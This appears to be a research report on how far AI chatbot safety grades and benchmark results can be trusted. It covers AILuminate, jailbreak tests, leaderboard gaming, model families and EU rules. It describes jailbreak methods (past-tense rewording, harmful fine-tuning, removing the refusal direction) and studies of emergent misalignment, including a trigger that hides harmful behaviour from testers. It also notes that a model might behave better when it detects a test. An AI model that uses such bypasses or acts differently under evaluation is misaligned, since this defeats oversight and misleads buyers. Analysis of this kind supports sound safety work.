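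Under MLCommons' rules, a grade applies only to the system tested, not to others like it. The system a developer advertises must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one tested, and anyone who adds instructions to a graded system must present it as untested. The rules also require anyone who quotes a grade to give the system's name, the language, the benchmark version and the date they looked up the grade. Limiting grades to tested systems is strict by the standards of the car and medical device industries, but it is probably right for systems whose behaviour can change with a paragraph of instructions.

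### The same chatbots under attack

The ordinary test includes only simple attempts to mislead a chatbot. The jailbreak benchmark adds more sophisticated ones. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards, for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a role-play. MLCommons first gives each system a baseline grade, then tests it again with publicly known jailbreaks and reports the difference between the two results, which it calls the Resilience Gap.

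MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers 39 systems. Under attack, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. Four kept their grade, but MLCommons reports that none matched its ordinary safety rating. Three systems were rated Very Good before the attacks, and none was rated better than Good afterwards.

In the biggest drops, five systems fell from Good to Poor and one fell from Very Good to Fair. Based on the grade cut-offs, the share of answers that the judges flagged rose from at most 23.1% to at least 46.3% for each of the five. For the other system, it rose from at most 7.7% to at least 23.1%, so it at least tripled. A drop of a single grade is harder to interpret, because a system near a cut-off could lose a grade after a small change in that share.

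These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Developers can train their systems against well-known jailbreaks, and real attackers adapt to the system they are attacking. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that improved its prompts after each attempt, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others, so a fixed list of attacks may also rank systems in the wrong order.

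MLCommons anonymised the results because the benchmark is still a draft. Without names, the results are nearly useless to a buyer, though researchers can still use them. For named systems, a buyer could turn to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research organisation FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar cost is easier to interpret than a grade, but it could fall as soon as someone finds a better attack.

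AILuminate also sends only one prompt per conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), from Cisco, a network company that sells AI security products, compared attackers' success rates using single prompts and longer conversations. The rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A buyer therefore couldn't correct a single-prompt score by adding a fixed margin.

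### Does the grade measure safety?

Benchmark developers often give little evidence that their tests measure what they are supposed to. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Many aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a definition that other researchers would accept.

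AILuminate does better than most on definitions because its standard is public. But those definitions sometimes differ from what a buyer would consider safe. In the category for specialised advice, human raters check whether an answer about medicine or law includes a disclaimer, and are instructed in the guidelines not to check whether it is accurate. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine can pass by telling the user to consult a doctor.

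The grade also doesn't measure how a chatbot responds to harmless requests. A chatbot that refused every question would never violate the standard, so it would earn Excellent if the judges made no mistakes. MLCommons forbids developers from training a system to refuse whole topics from the hazard list, but the score includes no penalty for doing so.

Other tests measure both risky answers and needless refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports the two rates separately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests of this balance with a new test for common attacks. The balance matters because improving one property can damage another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which training for one goal, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others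 worse.

#### Safetywashing

A safety score might also measure little more than general ability. To test this, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then correlated this score with results on various safety tests. Many of the correlations were high, including one of about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

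Cisco cites meta-analyses in which many safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than with safety. Such benchmarks lack discriminant validity, because they can't separate safety from capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity.

A safety test may still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability scores. A model that knows more may be more truthful, and a buyer benefits from that whatever the cause. But if a safety score only repeats the information in the capability score, it adds almost no evidence to a certificate.

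AILuminate appeared after *Safetywashing*, so Ren, Basart and colleagues didn't test it. Its English grades don't seem to follow ability closely. Google's small Gemma 2 model, with 9 billion parameters, got Very Good, while GPT-4o and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got only Good. Fifteen systems are too few to be sure, but this is mildly reassuring.

A weak model can also get a good safety score because it misunderstands a request and so gives no harmful answer. Some open systems seemed "safe by accident" in this way when MLCommons tried out prompts that combined text with images. Improving such a system's understanding could make it less safe without any change to its safety training, which is a good reason not to apply one version's grade to the next.

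#### Changing the wording

Small changes of wording can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded requests for harmful instructions as questions about how people used to do the same thing. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests. When the researchers tried up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each request, it complied with at least one rewording for 88% of the requests.

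Some of that increase comes from the 20 attempts. If a model gave a harmful answer 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, 20 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 88% of the time. AILuminate's score is the share of single answers that violate the standard, which is a sensible measure of the risk of accidents but a poor measure of the risk from persistent users. If a chatbot violates the standard on 1% of attempts, a user who tries 100 slightly different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one violating answer, again assuming independence.

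Testing more wordings of each request would help, but rewordings of the same request aren't independent, so they add less information than an equal number of new requests.

### The best of 27

Developers can also get a better result without training on the test or improving their system, by submitting many variants and publishing only the best score. The best-known evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes don't measure safety, but submitting many variants would work on any noisy test.

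Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the operators let some companies test models privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The probability that all of them score less than x standard deviations above the average is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single variant. Setting this to one half gives Φ(x) = 0.975, so x = 1.95, and the best score is as likely to be more than 1.95 standard deviations above the average as less. The expected best score is slightly higher, at 2.0 standard deviations, because the best score is occasionally far above 1.95.

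By AILuminate's numbers, a chatbot that violates the standard on 14% of English weapons prompts should be graded Good in that category. Ignoring judge error, it has about a 5% chance of getting a measured violation rate below 12.2% and being graded Very Good. If a developer submitted 27 equally safe variants whose results varied independently, the chance that at least one was graded Very Good would be more than three quarters.

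Real variants also differ in quality, and choosing a better one is legitimate, but the published score reflects both quality and luck. A fresh test of the chosen variant would separate the two, because the luck wouldn't carry over.

Singh, Nan and colleagues also found unequal access to the leaderboard's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. To test whether the data helped, they trained a model with different amounts of it. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related automatic test, rose from 23.5% without the data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix. The model had learned what this kind of user asks and likes, without having seen the test questions.

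The operators, then called LMArena, denied that this was unfair. They replied that any developer may submit models for private testing, that they had published this policy in 2024, and that a company which submits more models doesn't harm one that submits fewer. They also objected that the gain from 23.5% to 49.9% came from Arena-Hard, not the leaderboard itself. This objection is fair, since nobody has shown that the effect is as large on the leaderboard. But equal access to private testing doesn't remove the bias towards lucky scores. Every company can benefit from that bias, but large companies can afford to test more variants.

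Llama 4 is also an example of a score that did not apply to the released product. The variant that reached second place was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When the operators later added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

AILuminate's published grades cover a selected set of systems. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the criteria but have no published grade. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. MLCommons deserves credit for naming them, which shows readers that the list is incomplete. Companies that sponsored the project could also choose to have their systems included, so the concern about paid testers' incentives applies here too.

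### Faulty test items

Even if nobody games a test, its items may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model must fix a real software fault, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having software developers screen the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

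That percentage applies only to the problems that OpenAI chose because models struggled with them, and such problems are more likely to be faulty. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed, but gives no estimate for the 362 problems that OpenAI left out.

OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which is known as contamination. Together, these two faults can reverse a ranking. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that has memorised the published solution passes, while one that works out its own may fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The same year, it found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

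A judge that marks an acceptable answer as unsafe is AILuminate's equivalent of a flawed test in SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders could inspect SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests are public, but they can't inspect AILuminate's official prompts or judges in the same way.

### Defences and what they cost

AILuminate's main defence is to keep its official prompts secret, which makes it harder for developers to memorise them. But this also means that users have to trust MLCommons to find its own mistakes. The secrecy isn't complete, because testing a model that runs on a developer's computers normally means sending the prompts there.

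Since the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, a developer could also train a chatbot on the practice set to learn the suppliers' style. If the chatbot did much better on the practice set than on the official one, that would suggest it had memorised prompts. Comparing the scores would not show whether it had learned only the suppliers' style, because it would then do equally well on both sets.

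*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes a register of these failure modes. The register grew out of work on AILuminate's predecessor, whose developers had identified several risks that could give users a false sense of safety. Ghosh and colleagues list the countermeasures they adopted in version 1.0 of AILuminate. They prohibited training on the sample prompts and kept the judges secret. They did not add marked text that would reveal whether a model had trained on the prompts, compare the prompts with those of real users, or limit each developer to very few evaluations.

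MLCommons holds some new prompts in reserve to limit the damage from leaks. But every replacement makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's, because the new prompts may be easier or harder. MLCommons could run old and new prompts on the same systems, though this would cost money and expose the new prompts a little earlier.

A chatbot's grade can also change because the reference changes. If small open models improved until the reference for English weapons prompts fell from 24.4% to 12%, a chatbot that stayed at 20% would drop from Good to Fair. MLCommons intends the standard to rise in this way, which may be good for the industry, but readers can't compare an old grade with a new one unless they also know the reference scores.

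A limit on submissions reduces the advantage of trying 27 variants, but it also hurts an honest developer who finds a fault after the first test and wants credit for fixing it. A reasonable compromise would be to allow more attempts but publish all of them, or to retest the final choice on prompts not used in the selection. Either would remove most of the benefit of luck, though a developer could still select variants privately on the practice set.

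When MLCommons runs a test itself, it can control the settings and count the attempts. It still depends on providers for access, as the three missing systems show, and a provider can change a hosted model after the test. None of these defences helps much if the model detects the test and behaves better during it.

Buyers would probably benefit most from adding an independent re-run of the official test on the system as installed. A full test needs only 12,000 short answers per language, plus the judging, so computing costs should be modest compared with the cost of developing a product. But MLCommons would have to run the test itself or share its secret prompts and judges with more testers, and each extra tester makes a leak more likely.

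### What MLCommons says a grade does not establish

Ghosh and colleagues wanted a single overall grade that would help people without technical training decide whether to release or buy a system. One of five labels gives little information for such a decision, and MLCommons attaches several warnings to the grade.

MLCommons states in its reports that the tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem, while a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness. (In medicine, the similar term "negative predictive value" refers to how far a patient can trust a clean result, which is almost the opposite.) The judges raise many false alarms, so even a bad result needs checking before anyone treats it as proof.

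MLCommons also states that experts, not real malicious or vulnerable users, wrote the test prompts, and that the results don't cover long conversations or hazards outside the 12 categories. According to MLCommons, a good grade indicates that a system's risk within the tested scope is low, or lower than that of the reference models, "not that it is risk free".

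## Language-model families: what tested models reveal about the next one

MLCommons lets a grade cover only the system it tested. Buyers and regulators often want to use the results of models that passed to draw conclusions about an untested model, because developers replace language models every few months. The untested model may be a new member of a known family, such as Meta's Llama 3, or the first member of a new family.

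### How much one family counts

Kaur's correction for prompts written from one template also works for models from one family. If every pair of results has correlation r, the effective sample size of n models is

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The divisor comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent results, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n, and correlation between the results multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)r. The value of r is roughly the share of the variation between models that comes from differences between families. If r is 1, members of a family behave identically, and if it is 0, they are no more alike than unrelated models.

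With r = 0.8, twenty models from one family count as 20/16.2, or about 1.2 independent designs. Testing more models from that family hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or 1.25. If the tester instead takes four models from each of five unrelated families, each family counts as 4/3.4, or 1.18, and the five together count as 5.9.

The 0.8 figure is only an assumption, but there is some evidence about realistic values. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared safety results for 41 models from 12 developers. After adjusting for the models' knowledge, they found that differences between developers accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in models' rankings for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 57% for resisting jailbreaks. These shares are crude estimates of r, because they rest on a few models per developer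 and one developer can have several families.

| Correlation r | Twenty models from one family | Four models from each of five families |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.57 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.9 |

Even at the lowest value, a developer that tests twenty of its own models learns no more about models in general than it would from testing three unrelated ones.

The correlation also depends on the test. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares language models that judge other models' answers. Two judges from the same developer, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were more alike than judges from different families on every benchmark with data. But judges from the same developer differed much more on some benchmarks than on others, and one of the benchmarks where they differed more had adversarial questions. A tester who finds that two related models behave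 alike on ordinary prompts therefore can't assume that they will on adversarial ones.

### A bound for an untested family

Suppose a tester takes k families at random from some population, tests each one, and all of them pass. The calculation behind the rule of three, with families in place of trials, gives the 95% upper limit on the chance p that the next family fails:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Families tested, all passing | Upper limit on the chance that the next one fails | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
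|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 2% |

The upper limit is a worst case consistent with the data, so the last column gives a more ordinary estimate, 1/(k + 2), from Laplace's rule. The rule assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before testing, an assumption the upper limit doesn't need.

If all 41 models in Wang and colleagues' study had passed a safety test, a tester would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 7% by treating the models as independent, or at 22% by counting the 12 developers instead.

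The bound assumes that the families are a random sample, that their results are independent and that every pass is genuine. Random sampling is the least realistic of these assumptions. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) state that their families are a working grouping rather than a probability sample from all possible families. Developers also decide which models to release and whether to allow testing. The next family is always newer than the tested ones and often more capable, so it is hard to treat as a random draw from the same population.

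It isn't clear how to count families. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 30 families, or 53 if versions trained to follow instructions count separately. If all of them passed, counting those versions separately would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 9.5% to 5.5% without any new evidence.

Patterns in a handful of models can also disappear when more are tested. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at resisting harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a regulator who had based a rule on the early pattern would have been relying on chance.

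### Predicting capability scores

Forecasters can do much better than the bound when they predict capability, because capability scores follow regular curves. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark results for 77 models in 21 families. Three summary scores captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, which reflects a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%.

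Within a family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training:

ability = ν + θ × log(compute).

Each family has its own ν and θ, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. In families with consistent training methods, the line explained more than 90% of the variation.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and used the curves to predict how 30 stronger ones would perform on difficult tasks. They also published predictions in May 2024, checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and report that the predictions held up well. This is good evidence that they had not simply tuned the method to models they already knew. But the method predicts a model's results on hard tests from its results on easier ones, so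 someone must already have built the model and run the easier tests.

Maia Polo and colleagues try to predict how well a model will perform before anyone trains it. Their method, Sloth, assumes that a given increase in model size or training data has the same effect on a skill in every family. It also assumes that families differ only in their starting level, which reflects the quality of their data and anything else specific to them. Testing one small model is enough to estimate that level, and Sloth then predicts how the family's larger models will perform. A version with one starting level for all families, which needs no tested model from the family being predicted, also did well on some of the 12 benchmarks. But Maia Polo and colleagues consider the method's main limitation to be that it usually needs at least one.

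Cai and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Sloth's, add margins of error to their predictions. They predicted scores for models such as Llama 3 70B from data that included smaller members of each family, and nearly all of their 95% intervals contained the actual score. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for two reasoning tests on which scores don't rise consistently with model size.

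Small models may also all score zero on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes giving them hints, measuring how accuracy changes with the amount of help, and using the results to predict how larger models will score without hints. This could help predict a dangerous capability that only the largest model in a family might have.

Prediction errors for a family with no tested members are harder to find, because many studies give the forecaster some results from the new family. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), the best method predicted the scores of held-out families with an average error of 1.5 points and ordered about 90% of model pairs correctly, but the new models had already answered a tenth of the questions. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) held out each of four families of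 models that work with images and text, and found that most results lay close to the predicted curves, though a few deviated noticeably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports better predictions for unseen families than older methods. Knowing the average error may be enough for a company planning its next model, but a class claim can fail because of a few models far from the curve.

Such a failure can also go unnoticed. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) used 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to choose a small, fixed set of informative questions, then ranked three models from other developers with them. The ranking was perfect for five of nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. For both scoring methods on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, the order was roughly reversed, and the results contained no sign of the error. Three models form only three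 pairs to rank, so this is weak evidence about how often the method fails, but it does show that success on other tests doesn't guarantee success on the next one.

### Safety doesn't follow the same curves

Nobody has found comparably regular curves for safety behaviour. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran five sets of safety tests on 26 small language models. The results depended heavily on the model family and the set of tests, and didn't rise or fall steadily with model size.

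Wang and colleagues compared capability and safety more directly. They combined two knowledge tests into one score and correlated it with other results for about 20 models. The correlation was +0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added more models, the two safety correlations moved to −0.16 and +0.34, although changes of that size could be due to chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlations between knowledge and safety varied in sign and were weak on average. A tester who knows that a new model is slightly more capable than its relatives therefore can't tell whether it will be safer.

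Two of Meta's models show how much a safety score can change between versions. Wang and colleagues tested both on AgentHarm, which gives a model tools and measures how much of a harmful task it completes. On a scale where 1 is safest, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.78 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.39. The two models are the same size, and their scores on a hard science test differed by only about three points. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so the newer model may have scored lower because it was better at completing tasks. Each score also comes from only one run on 44 tasks. But if a certificate had required a score of 0.7, Llama 3.1 would have passed and Llama 3.3 would have failed.

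The contrast probably arises because developers create the two properties at different stages of training. Capability comes largely from the long first stage, which uses enormous amounts of text, while refusals come mostly from a shorter later stage that developers often revise. Cai and colleagues' estimates fit this explanation. Common-sense reasoning depended strongly on model size, with a coefficient of 0.84. The coefficient was only 0.19 for following instructions, which models also learn mainly in the later stage.

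### Failures that developers share

Different families have things in common, because developers train on much of the same internet text, use similar architectures and copy one another's methods. The calculation of 5.9 independent designs left this out. If results from different families also had a correlation of 0.3, an invented figure, the five families of four would count as only 2.4 independent designs.

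In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also agree on them. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, since two models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong. Some of the agreement therefore probably reflects the questions more than the models.

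The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On HuggingFace, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Kim and colleagues also found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They know of no public statement linking the two. A tester who relied on company names would count them as two families, though they may belong to the same one.

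Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the simplest version of Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, which is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with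 models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Language models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. With correlations this high, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. However, the correlations may overstate how alike the models are, because surprising events would mislead any forecaster and some answers may have been in the models' training data.

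None of these three studies tested whether models give dangerous answers to the same requests, so their findings should be applied to safety with some caution. If the similarity does extend to safety, a class claim is easier to support for a new family built by the usual methods, because that family will probably share the strengths and weaknesses of the tested ones. But the tested families give less information about a design that departs from those methods. If all of them fail on a kind of request that the test leaves out, adding another family to the test won't reveal the failure.

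Similarity also affects tests in which one language model grades another. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, grading without an answer key, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A judge from another company can therefore still be biased if it makes similar mistakes to the model it grades.

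### Small changes within a family

Fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on a small set of new examples, can also make members of a family differ. Companies do this to adapt a model to their own products. Cai and colleagues treat fine-tuned models as separate families because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful requests that it answered with seriously harmful content rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of harmless instructions and answers, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8%. Those models are obsolete and developers have since added safeguards to their fine-tuning services, so the rates don't describe current products. But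 a customer who fine-tuned on Alpaca would have had no reason to suspect that the original model's safety results no longer applied.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, such as what it wished for, the resulting model gave answers that were hostile to people or otherwise harmful about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the code alone didn't cause it.

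In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It then gave harmful answers to other questions when the trigger was present but almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have passed the model.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect more reliably in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in three model families from different developers, and in a model with only half a billion parameters. The weakness is fairly general, though its size varies between models and datasets, so a certificate for the original model shouldn't automatically cover fine-tuned versions.

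### The argument from known mechanisms

The bound for an untested family is calculated only from passes and failures. An engineer might object that nobody tests 59 kinds of bridge before trusting the next one. If a tester knows why the earlier designs passed, and can check that the same cause operates in the new one, a few tests may be enough, as with the two cars that represent a WLTP family.

This objection is correct, and a calculation shows how much a known mechanism can add. Suppose a tester is 90% confident that a mechanism makes every family pass, and that half of all families would pass if it doesn't. After three families pass, the odds that the mechanism works rise from 9 to 1 to 72 to 1, and the chance that the next family fails is about 0.7%. If the tester had started with only 50% confidence, that chance would be 5.6%. For a tester who assumes no mechanism, the upper limit on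 the chance of failure after three passes is 63%. As in Zhao and colleagues' work on driverless cars, most of the reassurance comes from what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

To justify such confidence, a tester would need to know what causes the safe behaviour, how to check for that cause in a new model, and when it stops working. The capability curves are useful regularities, but they don't identify a cause, and there are no equivalent curves for safety behaviour.

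Researchers have found some causes by looking inside models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models from several families. In each one, a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused. Suppressing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

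This supports the unwelcome class claim that anyone who can edit an open model's internals can probably remove its refusals. Finding the pattern in a new model wouldn't show that the model refuses the right requests, or still refuses them when someone rewords them.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a similar study by OpenAI's researchers, identified internal features that resemble a character the model is playing, including a "toxic persona" whose activity helped predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. A developer could monitor such a feature after every update instead of assuming that the update changed nothing. But monitoring it would detect only one known kind of failure, and a new model family might represent the same behaviour differently or fail for another reason.

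The best-understood mechanisms are outside the model. A language model with no internet connection and no tools can't send an email or delete a customer's files, whichever family it belongs to. Engineers can inspect and re-test the software that enforces those limits without knowing how the model was trained. A certifier could therefore make a class claim about certain actions across many families, as long as the isolation works and the customer keeps it in place. That claim wouldn't cover what the model writes to the person using it, which is what AILuminate grades.

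## EU and California rules on how far one approval reaches

Developers release new language models faster than anyone can fully assess them, so lawmakers have to decide when an earlier approval still counts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip some safety checks on a new model by showing that it is no more dangerous than one already assessed. California's lawmakers considered a related rule while drafting SB 813, a 2026 law on outside auditors, but left it out of the version they passed.

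### Safe reference models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because these models could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet the duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its relevant part is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

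A developer that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

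Appendix 2 allows a shortcut in which the developer compares a new model with one that has already been assessed, called the reference model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a new model might qualify for the shortcut on cyber-attacks but not on manipulation.

A "safe reference model" must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, in a report the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, this knowledge is assumed for the developer's own models, and for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

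The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions. First, the developer must be unable to reasonably foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, its scores on light-weight benchmarks, for both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

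Benchmark scores contain measurement error, and a developer may lack information about the reference model. The Code therefore requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but gives no figure.

### What the developer saves

The exemption from outside testing probably saves the most work. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators normally have to test the model for each systemic risk, and the Code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A similarly safe model doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question.

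The developer is also excused from giving independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, it can stop sending the AI Office the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a developer's most capable models.

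The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations and explain to the AI Office why both models meet their conditions. It must also update its report if an incident, including one involving a similar model, undermines its reasons for thinking the new model safe. An incident involving the reference model can therefore affect the new model's approval too.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped.

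### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer's model A has completed the full assessment, and the developer wants to release a smaller and cheaper model B. It runs both on four tests of 400 questions each. (All the scores are invented.) If a and b are the two models' scores, the 95% upper limit on B's true lead over A is

(b − a) + 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/400 + b(1 − b)/400].

| Test | Model A | Model B | Upper limit on B's lead |
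|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 74% | 67% | −1.7 points |
| Programming | 66% | 59% | −1.4 points |
| Cyber-attack tasks | 40% | 34% | −0.4 points |
| Laboratory biology | 45% | 49% | +9.8 points |

On cyber-attacks, B scores lower than A on every relevant test, and even the upper limits on the difference, B minus A, are below zero. If B's safeguards are as strong as A's and nothing else suggests a greater danger, the developer can release B without outside cyber testing.

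On biology, B scores four points higher. That is little more than one standard error, but B's true lead could be almost ten points. A safety margin is meant to count this uncertainty against the new model, so the developer should bring in outside evaluators for biological weapons rather than call the difference a minor increase or attribute it to chance.

Equal scores wouldn't settle the matter either. If both models got 50% on a test of 400 questions, B's true lead could still be 5.8 points. Reducing that limit to two points would take about 3,400 questions, which is a lot for a light-weight benchmark. The developer could use fewer by comparing the models question by question, because related models tend to fail on the same questions.

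Suppose B has been on sale for a few months when someone discovers that A is much better at attacking power grids than its developer believed. A loses its status as a safe reference for cyber-attacks, and the six-month period begins. B can stay on the market during that period unless the developer concludes that B's own risks are unacceptable. Since developers often replace models within months, B could be obsolete before anyone outside the company has tested it.

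### How much the comparison proves

Models on sale before July 2025 can serve as references even if they never went through the Code's assessment. The experts who chaired the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of that time.

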